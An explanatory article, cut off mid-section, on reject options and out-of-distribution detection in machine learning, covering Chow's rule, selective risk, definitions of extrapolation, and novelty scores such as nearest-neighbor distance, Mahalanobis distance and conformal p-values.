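# Out-of-distribution detection with a reject option: when a model should abstain because the shift requires extrapolation

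## What is a reject option, and what counts as out of distribution?

A reject option lets a machine-learning model abstain on an input instead of predicting. It is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as in medical diagnosis, and where a person can handle the inputs that the model rejects. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the related task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). Both a reject option and OOD detection are relevant when a model is used in conditions that its training data did not contain.

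Predicting bike rentals is a simple example of deciding whether a model should abstain. The public UCI data set *Bike Sharing* contains hourly and daily rental counts from Capital Bikeshare for 2011 and 2012, along with the weather and season. In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) used only spring, summer and autumn data to fit two models that predict rentals from the weather, then tested them on winter data. Cold and wet days also occur in autumn, so the pattern may well continue into winter. But the training data don't show how riders behave in a week of hard frost, and both models' squared error more than doubled in winter.

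### Coverage and selective risk

A model with a reject option combines a predictor with a rule that accepts or rejects each input. When the predictor is a classifier, the pair is called a selective classifier. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as (h, g), where h maps an input x to a label and g gives x a confidence score. The model outputs h(x) if the score reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. The same construction works for a model that predicts a number, such as a rental count. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), covers both kinds of predictor.

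Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts, and selective risk is its average loss on the inputs it accepts. Let c(x) be 1 where the model accepts x and 0 where it abstains, and let ℓ(y, h(x)) be the loss from predicting h(x) when the truth is y. Then

coverage = E[c(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(Y, h(X)) · c(X)] / E[c(X)]

where E is the average over the distribution that produces the inputs and labels. Take a classifier that errs on 120 of 1,000 test inputs, and suppose its rule rejects 200 inputs, 80 of which it would have got wrong. That leaves 40 errors among 800 accepted inputs. Coverage is 0.8, and the selective risk under 0/1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) falls from 0.12 to 0.05. The rule has also discarded 120 correct answers.

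A stricter threshold would normally lower both risk and coverage further, so *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective classifier by its risk-coverage curve, which gives the selective risk at each level of coverage. Both quantities depend on the distribution as well as the model. If the selective risk is 0.05 on autumn days, we can't infer the risk in January without some further link between the two distributions.

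### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how much a model should reject when the underlying probabilities are known. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), the 1957 paper derived the optimal classifier both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on the abstention rate. "Chow's rule" usually refers to the fixed-penalty version, in which the model abstains when the expected loss of predicting exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

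In the notation of Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the smallest expected loss that any prediction can achieve at x is

r*(x) = min over ŷ of Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(y, ŷ)

and ε is the cost of rejecting. The model predicts where r*(x) < ε, abstains where r*(x) > ε, and may do either where they are equal. The proof is short. The total expected cost is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input does not affect the cost at another, so taking the cheaper action at every input minimizes the whole.

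Under 0/1 loss, the expected loss of a label is the probability that it is wrong, so r*(x) = 1 − max_y p(y | x). If abstaining has a loss of 0.1, the model predicts only when its top class has probability above 0.9. At 0.85 it abstains, because a guess would have an expected loss of 0.15. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the two-class rule in this threshold form, with the relative losses for error and rejection fixing the threshold. With two classes, the larger probability is never below one half, so the model would never abstain if the loss for rejection were above 0.5.

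When errors have unequal losses, a model may need to abstain even if its top class is very probable. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 0.3. If the probability of disease is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5 for answering "healthy" and 0.95 for answering "ill". The model should therefore refer the patient, although "healthy" has probability 0.95.

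Designers often can't express the loss from a rejection in the same units as the loss from an error. They can instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy as Chow's solves both problems. It uses the best available classifier, rejects x when the expected loss there is above a threshold, and randomizes if necessary at the threshold. In practice, the hard part is finding a score that ranks inputs by expected loss. With such a score, the threshold follows from the rejection loss, the risk cap or the coverage target.

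### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input is in a familiar region but its label is still uncertain. The bike model may have been trained on hundreds of records of mild, cloudy afternoons, but if rentals on such afternoons vary widely, more records of the same kind would not narrow the spread. In their survey, ambiguity also includes errors that occur because the model's form is too simple for the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Novelty rejection applies when the input differs too much from anything in the training set, whether because of a gap in the data, a broken sensor, a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, or a change in the world since training.

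Chow's rule uses only the probabilities of the labels given x, not the input density p(x), so it has no separate term for novelty. If the true p(y | x) were available, r*(x) would give the right decision even for an unusual input, such as a frosty January morning. In practice the model supplies an estimate of p(y | x), which the training data constrain only in the regions they cover.

For the bike model the problem is easy to write down. If f(x) is its forecast, its expected squared error at x is

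Var(Y | x) + (f(x) − E[Y | x])²

The first term is the spread of rentals in that weather, or ambiguity, and the second is the model's own error. We can estimate their sum for autumn days from held-out records. We have no records for winter, and using the autumn estimate there would assume what we need to show, that it still applies.

Chow's rule needs good probability estimates even when the inputs are not novel. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the classes. But choosing those thresholds requires data, which a novel region lacks.

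Neural networks can fail here by becoming more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. As a number α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region, where the class scores change linearly with α, generally at different rates. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so as these widen, the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

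For example, if two classes have scores 2α and α, the leading class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 5. With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule would accept every input on this ray beyond α ≈ 2.2. Hein and colleagues conclude that a reject option will not catch such inputs. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not cover all classifiers. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so Chow's rule would abstain there.

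According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a standard classifier learns how labels depend on inputs but has no information about P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Novelty rejection therefore usually needs a model of the training inputs, often a separate filter that screens inputs before they reach the predictor. Because such a filter doesn't model how labels depend on inputs, it readily passes a familiar input whose label is highly uncertain.

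### Environments and kinds of shift

What counts as novel depends on the conditions that the training data cover. These conditions, such as different hospitals, seasons or image styles, are called training environments. Müller and colleagues give the example of a classifier that diagnoses disease from magnetic resonance images, where each brand of scanner is an environment because the images are not fully standardized. Domain generalization aims to use data from several environments to build a model that also works in one it has never encountered. In domain adaptation, by contrast, samples from the new environment are available during training.

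Strictly, "out of distribution" (OOD) describes where an input came from, not how strange it looks. If a model is trained on autumn data, a mild January day is OOD because it comes from the winter distribution, even though its weather may match an October record almost exactly. Such an input can be easy to predict, and an in-distribution input can be hard to predict if it is rare.

One way distributions can differ is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a corrupted version of the same photographs, in which a noisy picture of a frog keeps the label "frog".

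Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on these corrupted photographs and on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. They compared each classifier with an ideal ordering that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. As the shift grew stronger, the classifiers fell further below this ideal, and abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs. They call the result "over-confidently wrong". So confidence can stop being a useful guide to rejection even when every input still has one of the familiar labels.

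Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose true class was not among its training classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, so any dish it predicts will be wrong.

The relation between input and label can change as well. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, was built to show this. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, but the labels contain random noise, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The background color matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. In the third, the association is reversed, so a model that relies on color is right only 10% of the time.

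Suppose training uses equal shares of the first two environments, both labels are equally common, and errors in shape and color are independent given the label. When the two cues agree, the odds in favor of their label are (0.75/0.25) × (0.85/0.15) = 17 to 1, a probability of 0.944. When they disagree, the likelier label has a probability of only 0.65. With a rejection cost of 0.1, a model using Chow's rule therefore predicts when the cues agree and abstains when they disagree, for a coverage of 67.5% and a selective risk of 5.6%. In the third environment, the cues agree on 30% of images, but the label they indicate is then wrong 75% of the time. Every combination of shape and color also occurs in training, so no single image has to look unfamiliar.

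The names of these shifts vary from paper to paper. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls a change in P(Y | X) conditional shift. Many other papers call it concept shift, but Tian and colleagues use that term for new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes semantic shift as a change in P(Y), but P(Y) also changes when only the proportions of known classes change.

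Mainstream OOD detection is mostly about semantic shift, which Yang and colleagues call the focal point of the field. They note that researchers more commonly use covariate shift to test how well a model generalizes. This division makes sense for a detector that only has to separate known classes from unknown ones. If the true class is not on the model's list, every available label has a 0/1 loss of 1, so rejecting is right whenever its loss is below 1. Under covariate shift, the correct label is still on the list and the model may well predict it, so a rule that rejects everything unfamiliar throws away good predictions along with bad ones. A reject option for shifts between hospitals or seasons has to handle covariate shift too.

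Winter may not be a pure covariate shift either. The weather changes, but a dry day at ten degrees might also bring out fewer riders in January than in April, and the designers can't check this without winter rental data. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the test labels is not feasible without some assumption about the kind of shift. Whether the bike model should answer in January therefore depends partly on what its designers are willing to assume about how riders behave in winter.

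## When does a shift require extrapolation?

A shift requires extrapolation when the training data do not determine what the model should predict. Researchers define this in three ways, which often produce different results for the same input. Under the geometric definition, an input requires extrapolation if it lies outside the region that the training points enclose. Under the support-based definition, it does if it has little or no density in the training distribution. Under the model-based definition, it does if models that fit the training data equally well make different predictions for it.

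### Outside the convex hull

The geometric definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region that contains every training point. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

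x = Σ α_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1

A computer can check this by linear programming, without constructing the hull itself.

The hull excludes unusual combinations as well as extreme values. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) imagine a clinical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, but with Hispanic patients aged only 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient of 50 is then outside the hull, even though 50 is an ordinary age in the data.

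With many variables, almost every new input is outside the hull, even if the distribution has not changed. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem about N points drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. If N is below 2^(d/2)/d, the probability that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 0 as d grows. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

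A high-dimensional ball has nearly all its volume close to the surface. In d dimensions, an inner ball with 90% of the radius holds 0.9^d of the volume, which is 81% in two dimensions but about 0.003% in a hundred. A new point is therefore almost always near the surface, where the training points are too sparse to enclose it.

The theorem's conclusion can still hold for images, even though they do not fill a ball uniformly and vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested simulated data that had only one underlying parameter but traced a bent path through many dimensions. The training set still had to grow exponentially to enclose new points, because the required size depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

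They also looked at real images, using 512 features from a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 10 of these features picked at random, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, none did. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so a model that abstained outside the hull would have rejected ordinary inputs.

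### How far outside?

One response is to measure how far an input is from the hull, as well as whether it is outside. Earlier that year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had found that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull in pixel space, the farthest by about 27% of the hull's diameter. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report distances from 1% to 27% of the diameter, with an average of 10%. For comparison, the average distance between two training images is about 36% of the diameter.

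Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as giving a classifier of everyday objects a liver scan. Only the second kind calls for OOD detection. In a response to Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh and Cao likewise say that an input outside the training set's convex hull need not be out of distribution.

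The convex hull of the training data can be a poor guide to which images are hard to classify. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the hull, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Accuracy fell even though, by the geometric definition, the original images require extrapolation and the replacements require only interpolation. People would also struggle to classify the replacements, which are blurry blends of training images.

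Distances from the hull become more meaningful in feature space, which consists of the values a trained network computes in its inner layers. In pixel space, the test images farthest from the hull are mostly very white or very black, while in feature space they tend to be images that have few similar training images. Yousefzadeh still found all CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull in the 64 features of a network's last hidden layer. That is unsurprising, since the theorem's threshold for 64 dimensions is about 67 million points and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

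Inputs that require only interpolation in input space can also require extrapolation in feature space. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) shows this with a network that has one input variable, two features and three training points. The training points lie on a straight line in feature space, but inputs between them do not, because the features are nonlinear. Only the training points therefore count as interpolation. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with a graded score that rises as an input's features move away from those of the training data.

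The share of test points outside the hull varies more in tabular data sets with a few dozen variables. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that it was 54% in a credit-risk data set with 23 variables. In veterans' health records, also with 23 variables but with almost 840,000 training samples, it was about 15%.

Predictions on such data are somewhat worse outside the hull. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) tested three classifiers on 109 data sets using the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.82 inside the hull to 0.78 outside it for logistic regression, from 0.85 to 0.76 for a support vector machine, and from 0.88 to 0.82 for a random forest. Abstaining on every point outside the hull would have discarded many correct answers to avoid a modest rise in errors.

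### Low training density

A hull can also contain large gaps. Suppose all the training days for a bike-rental model were either below 10 degrees or above 25. A day at 17 degrees is inside the hull, but the model has no data near it. Barbiero and colleagues point out that such an input may be harder to predict than one just outside the hull but close to training points.

Under the support-based definition, an input requires extrapolation if it is outside the support of the training distribution or in a region where the training density p_train(x) is very low. The support is, roughly, the set of inputs where p_train(x) is above zero.

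Inside the support, designers can correct for covariate shift with importance weighting. They weight each training example by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

where p_new is the density of inputs in deployment. Since P(Y | X) is the same in both distributions, the weights turn an average over the training distribution into an average over the new one:

E_new[ℓ(Y, h(X))] = E_train[w(X) · ℓ(Y, h(X))]

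The identity holds only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_new(x) is.

A classifier trained on 90% day and 10% night photographs might be deployed on an even mix of the two. To match that mix, each day photograph in the training data gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night photograph gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the classifier errs on 4% of day photographs and 20% of night ones, its error is 5.6% on the training mix. The weighted average is 12%, which is the correct error for deployment if the day and night photographs there each resemble those in training.

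If the training set has no night photographs, the night weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined. The day weight is 0.5, so the weighted average covers only half of the photographs the classifier will encounter. The designers can't estimate the error at night by reweighting daytime photographs.

Reweighting becomes unreliable where the training density is very low, even if it is above zero. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how much information weighted data contain. If half of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, a training set of 1,000 photographs with 100 taken at night has an effective sample size of about 360. With only 10 taken at night, each gets a weight of 50 and the effective sample size drops to about 40. The correction is still valid in principle, but the estimate for half of deployment then depends on ten photographs.

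A finite sample also can't show that the density somewhere is exactly zero, so any practical test of support needs a threshold on a distance or a smoothed density.

### Tests of support in the sciences

Environmental scientists face this problem when they map soil or vegetation from a limited number of field sites. A model fitted to lowland sites will still produce predictions for a mountain range. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking the "area of applicability", where a model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation estimates error by repeatedly fitting the model without part of the data and testing it on that part.

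They first put the variables on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model. For each new location, they then divide the distance to the nearest training point by the average distance between training points. The result is a dissimilarity index, which is 0 for an exact match. To set the threshold, they compute the same index for each training point, using only neighbors from other cross-validation folds, and take the 95th percentile.

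They chose the 95% level using 972 simulated prediction tasks on European climate data, in which they knew the true values everywhere. Inside the area, the average difference between the actual error and the cross-validation error was 0.002, for a simulated quantity that ranged from 0 to 1 in their case study. Outside it, the actual error was considerably higher. All these models were random forests. The match inside the area is close partly because they used the same simulations to choose the threshold.

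The nearest-neighbor distance can be the same whether a location has one similar training point or fifty. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this with a count of the training points within the threshold distance.

Research in materials science has tested whether inputs that people regard as OOD are actually outside the support of the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tasks. For each one, they removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as every compound that contains magnesium, and tested models on that group. The models mostly did well. On one large database, a graph neural network explained over 95% of the variance in formation energy in 85% of the tasks that left out one element. Boosted decision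 trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68% of those tasks.

Li and colleagues projected the models' representations of materials onto two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data around each test material. They call a material "representationally" OOD if that density is below a threshold. When they left magnesium compounds out of the training data, 76% of those compounds were still in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen compounds, 87% fell outside those regions, and the model explained almost none of the variance among the oxygen compounds. Earlier work had used a test on materials with five or more elements as evidence that large models extrapolate to new chemistry, but Li and colleagues found that 92% of those materials were inside the region that the training data cover.

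More training data also had different effects inside and outside that region. The error fell steadily for materials with five or more elements as the training set grew, but it rose about fivefold for hydrogen compounds when the training set grew from ten thousand to a million materials without hydrogen.

These results depend on how a model represents its inputs. Most of the models represented an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so magnesium could be close to elements in the training data. A language model that received element names as text did worst in most of the tasks that left out an element. If a representation gives every element its own variable, a new element is always outside the support.

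The two-dimensional projection is a weak point of the method. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight other projection methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner is outside the hull of the rest. All eight made many corners appear to lie between the others. Distances and densities measured in such a projection may likewise make extrapolation look like interpolation. Average error tends to fall as density rises, but Li and colleagues note that density is an imperfect guide to error.

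### Disagreement between models

The model-based definition starts from the predictions. Consider two functions that a designer might fit to data on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.2x(1 − x)

Their difference is 0.2x(1 − x), which is at most 0.05 on that interval. If the measurements have an error of 0.1 or so, a modest data set won't show which function is better. But f(5) = 5 and g(5) = 1, a difference of 4. The data don't determine which value is right, so the prediction at x = 5 depends on which function the designer happened to choose.

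King and Zeng (2006) call this gap "model dependence" in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a paper for political scientists. One of their examples is a model fitted to American data on inflation and presidential approval. The model might give a sensible estimate for a 2-percentage-point rise in inflation. It will also give an estimate for a 200-point rise, but the confidence interval is correct only if the model still holds there.

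They prove that the possible disagreement grows with distance from the data. Let x* be a point at the center of the data, where the two models nearly agree, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size. From x* to x, the first model's prediction can change by at most L₁|x − x*| and the second's by at most L₂|x − x*|. Hence

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)|x − x*| + |f(x*) − g(x*)|

In the example, x* = 0.5, and between 0 and 5 the slopes are at most 1 and 1.2 in absolute value. The bound at x = 5 is 2.2 × 4.5 + 0.05 = 9.95, and the actual difference is 4. This bound is only an upper limit, so two models may still agree far from the data.

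Nobody can fit every plausible model to check whether they disagree, so King and Zeng recommend tests that use only the explanatory variables. One test checks whether the point in question lies inside the convex hull of the data, which their algorithm made practical for the number of variables common in political science. Another measures the share of observations near that point, with distance based on the average difference per variable, as a fraction of that variable's range. The tests give quick warnings of model dependence, and they work better with a handful of variables than with thousands of pixels.

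### Assumptions that license extrapolation

How far plausible models can disagree depends on which models count as plausible. Two straight lines that stay within 0.05 of each other between x = 0 and x = 1 can differ by at most 0.45 at x = 5. For two quadratic curves the limit is 8.05, and arbitrary continuous functions can differ by any amount. A designer who knows the relation is linear can therefore use data that stop at x = 1 to predict fairly precisely at x = 5.

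The data between 0 and 1 can't confirm that the relation stays linear up to 5, so the designer needs another reason to believe it does. For example, suppose daily bike rentals in autumn rise by 100 for each degree, with 1,000 rentals at 5 degrees. A line may fit the autumn data very well, but it forecasts −100 rentals at −6 degrees.

In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) reply to critics who had proposed measures based on stronger assumptions. They accept that if those assumptions are correct, the critics' measures are appropriate and King and Zeng's own may be too conservative. They add that researchers usually aren't certain of the functional form.

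Models can also agree because they share a mistake, so agreement is only reassuring if the set of candidate models includes one that is close to the truth. In a random forest, every tree gives a constant prediction beyond the range of its training data, so the spread between trees stops growing there. Meyer and Pebesma use this to explain why prediction intervals from random forests do not reveal extrapolation. In the materials study, Li and colleagues trained five quite different kinds of model on data without hydrogen, and all five overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen compounds.

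### Extrapolation across environments

Sometimes the environment changes but every input still looks familiar. In Colored MNIST, a digit's color predicts its label well in the first training environment and slightly less well in the second, but is misleading in the test environment. Neither a hull test nor a density test will detect this change, because no single image looks unfamiliar. A designer can still ask what would happen if the change between the two training environments continued.

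Krueger and colleagues (2020) build a training method on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Let R_e be the model's average loss, or risk, in training environment e. An older approach minimizes the worst risk over all mixtures of the training environments:

max Σ λ_e R_e, with Σ λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ 0

Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, down to some limit. This extends the line between two environments beyond its ends.

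In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only color errs on 10% and 20% of images in the two training environments, and a model that uses only shape errs on 25% in both. The color model has the lower risk in every mixture of the two environments. With weights of −1 and 2, however, its extrapolated risk is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while the shape model's stays at 25%. The actual test environment corresponds to weights of −7 and 8, which give the color model an error of 90%.

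In practice, Krueger and colleagues prefer a simpler version that penalizes the variance of the risks across environments. On Colored MNIST, it reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and a best possible 75% from shape alone. But on a benchmark suite where they chose settings using only the training environments, the method scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 52.0%. The two also scored about the same on three other data sets.

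Like linearity, risk extrapolation depends on an assumption, in this case that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but by larger amounts. Two hospitals with different scanners may show how a model's risk changes with the scanner, but they don't show how it would change at a third hospital with different patients.

### Which definition does a reject option need?

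Chow's rule compares the expected loss from predicting with the loss from abstaining, and the model-based definition connects most directly to the loss from predicting. If two plausible predictors differ by D at an input, at least one of them is off by D/2 or more, whatever the true value is. At x = 5 in the example above, either f or g is wrong by at least 2, and the training data can't show which. If the true relation is among the candidates and they all agree to within D, none of them is off by more than D. Some guarantees for abstention use this bound.

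A convex hull test is too strict for images, since it would reject the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A support test is more useful, particularly when designers have little reason to trust their candidate models. For example, it would have flagged most of the oxygen compounds without requiring designers to choose a set of models to compare. But low density alone doesn't show that a prediction is bad, because a model with a sound assumption may still predict well where training data are sparse.

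The bike model's designers could fit several kinds of model to the autumn data and compare their forecasts for a week of hard frost. If the forecasts range from 200 to 800 rentals a day, at least one must be wrong by at least 300. Whether that justifies abstaining depends on how much harm an error that large would do. If the forecasts are close, the designers still need a reason to think that one of the models describes how people ride in winter.

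## How is a novelty score computed and turned into a decision to abstain?

A novelty score is higher the less an input resembles the training data. The model abstains when the score is above a threshold. Many papers use a confidence score with the opposite sign, but every formula below gives higher values to more novel inputs.

### Distance to the nearest neighbors

One simple novelty score is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training point. Suppose the training inputs have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k = 2. An input at 2.4 is 0.4 from its nearest neighbor and 0.6 from the next, so its score is 0.6. An input at 7 is 3 from its nearest neighbor and 4 from the next, so its score is 4. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to faulty training records. With k = 1, a single faulty record at 7 would reduce that input's score to 0.

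Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply this score to the features φ(x) in the last hidden layer of a neural network. They first scale each feature vector to length 1, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and then compute

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The score makes no assumption about the shape of the training data in feature space. It does assume that OOD inputs end up far from that data, which depends on what the network has learned. Sun and colleagues found that the method needs scaled features and works better when training has pulled each class into a compact group.

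### Setting the threshold

Designers usually set the threshold with in-distribution data alone. They score inputs held out from training, find the 95th percentile of the scores, and reject any new input that scores above it.

The held-out data matter because training points get novelty scores that are too low when a detector compares them with themselves. In the example above, each training point is its own nearest neighbor, so all five have a score of 1 for k = 2. If we leave each point out of its own comparison, the scores are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2. A threshold based on the first set of scores would be too low, and the model would reject too many ordinary inputs.

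The procedure fixes the false-alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that the model rejects, at about 5%. Statisticians call this the type 1 error, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses that term for the nearest-neighbor threshold. The procedure uses no OOD inputs, so it doesn't measure how many of them the model will miss. Suppose the threshold in the example is 1.5. The model would then reject every input from a broken sensor that produces values around 7, but accept every input from one that produces random values between 0 and 4. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases. If the novelty score were just a random number, this kind of threshold would still give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the model would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

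### Conformal p-values

The 95th percentile of a small sample may be well off the true one. Conformal p-values account for this and make the false-alarm statement exact for a finite sample. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of n held-out in-distribution inputs, called the calibration set. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the model abstains if p(x) ≤ 0.05. With 99 calibration scores, it abstains when at most four of them are as high as the new one.

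The proof is by counting. If the new input is in distribution and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the chance that it is one of the top five is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. The proof works for any novelty score and any distribution of inputs, but with fewer than 19 calibration inputs the p-value can't be as low as 0.05.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Designers must also choose the score without looking at the calibration set. Exchangeability can easily fail. With bike rentals, for example, if all the calibration days are in September, an ordinary November day is not exchangeable with them, although both are in autumn.

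The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 inputs, the long-run rate typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points, and for a set of 9,999, by about 0.2 points. Like the simpler threshold, the p-value gives no guarantee about how many OOD inputs will be missed.

### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the average of each class instead of with individual training points. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the score

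s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The matrix adjusts each distance for how much the training features vary in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 units from the mean has a score of 4/4 = 1 if the difference is in the first feature, but 4/0.25 = 16 if it is in the second.

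The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such clouds would imply softmax class probabilities, like those the network computes. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian features, and when Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, every class failed. The assumption can matter a lot. For example, if a class has training features at 0, 1, 9 and 10, its mean is 5, so an input at 5 has a Mahalanobis score of 0, the lowest possible, while its nearest-neighbor score for k = 2 is 4.

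Researchers first found the Mahalanobis score unstable on ImageNet, but later work largely solved the problem by normalizing the features, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

Another geometric approach uses the convex hull of each class in feature space. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) combines an input's distance to these hulls with its distance to the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. For example, an input might lie on the "cat" side of a boundary but close to it, and far from every cat in the training set. A model using this measure could abstain on that input even if its softmax confidence were high.

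### How stable is the decision?

A different sample of training data would have produced different class means, and some decisions would have changed. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measure this by repeatedly resampling the data behind a detector. For a score based on the distance to the nearest class mean, the standard deviation across samples is roughly

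T = σ / √n_c

where n_c is the number of examples in the nearest class and σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. If the score is s and the threshold is t, the chance that a new sample would reverse the decision is about Φ(−|s − t|/T), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

One of their data sets consists of skin lesion images, with 80 to 4,693 examples per class. Suppose that σ = 2 and that an input's score is 0.3 from the threshold. If the nearest class is the smallest one, T is 0.22 and the decision has a 9% chance of being reversed. If it is the largest, T is 0.03 and the chance is practically zero. A version of the formula with an extra term for their full detector explained 92% of the variance in the measured instability. When they replaced each class count with the average count, it explained only 28%.

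Lee and Kang tested 11 standard novelty scores on two image data sets, and nine of them, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores, tended to be higher where the decision was more stable. A high score is therefore not a sign of an unstable decision, and using one of these nine scores to choose which decisions to withhold did worse than choosing at random. A stable decision can also be wrong, since a detector can make the same mistake on every sample.

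### Scores from a classifier's outputs

The maximum softmax probability needs only the classifier's own output:

s(x) = 1 − max_y p(y | x)

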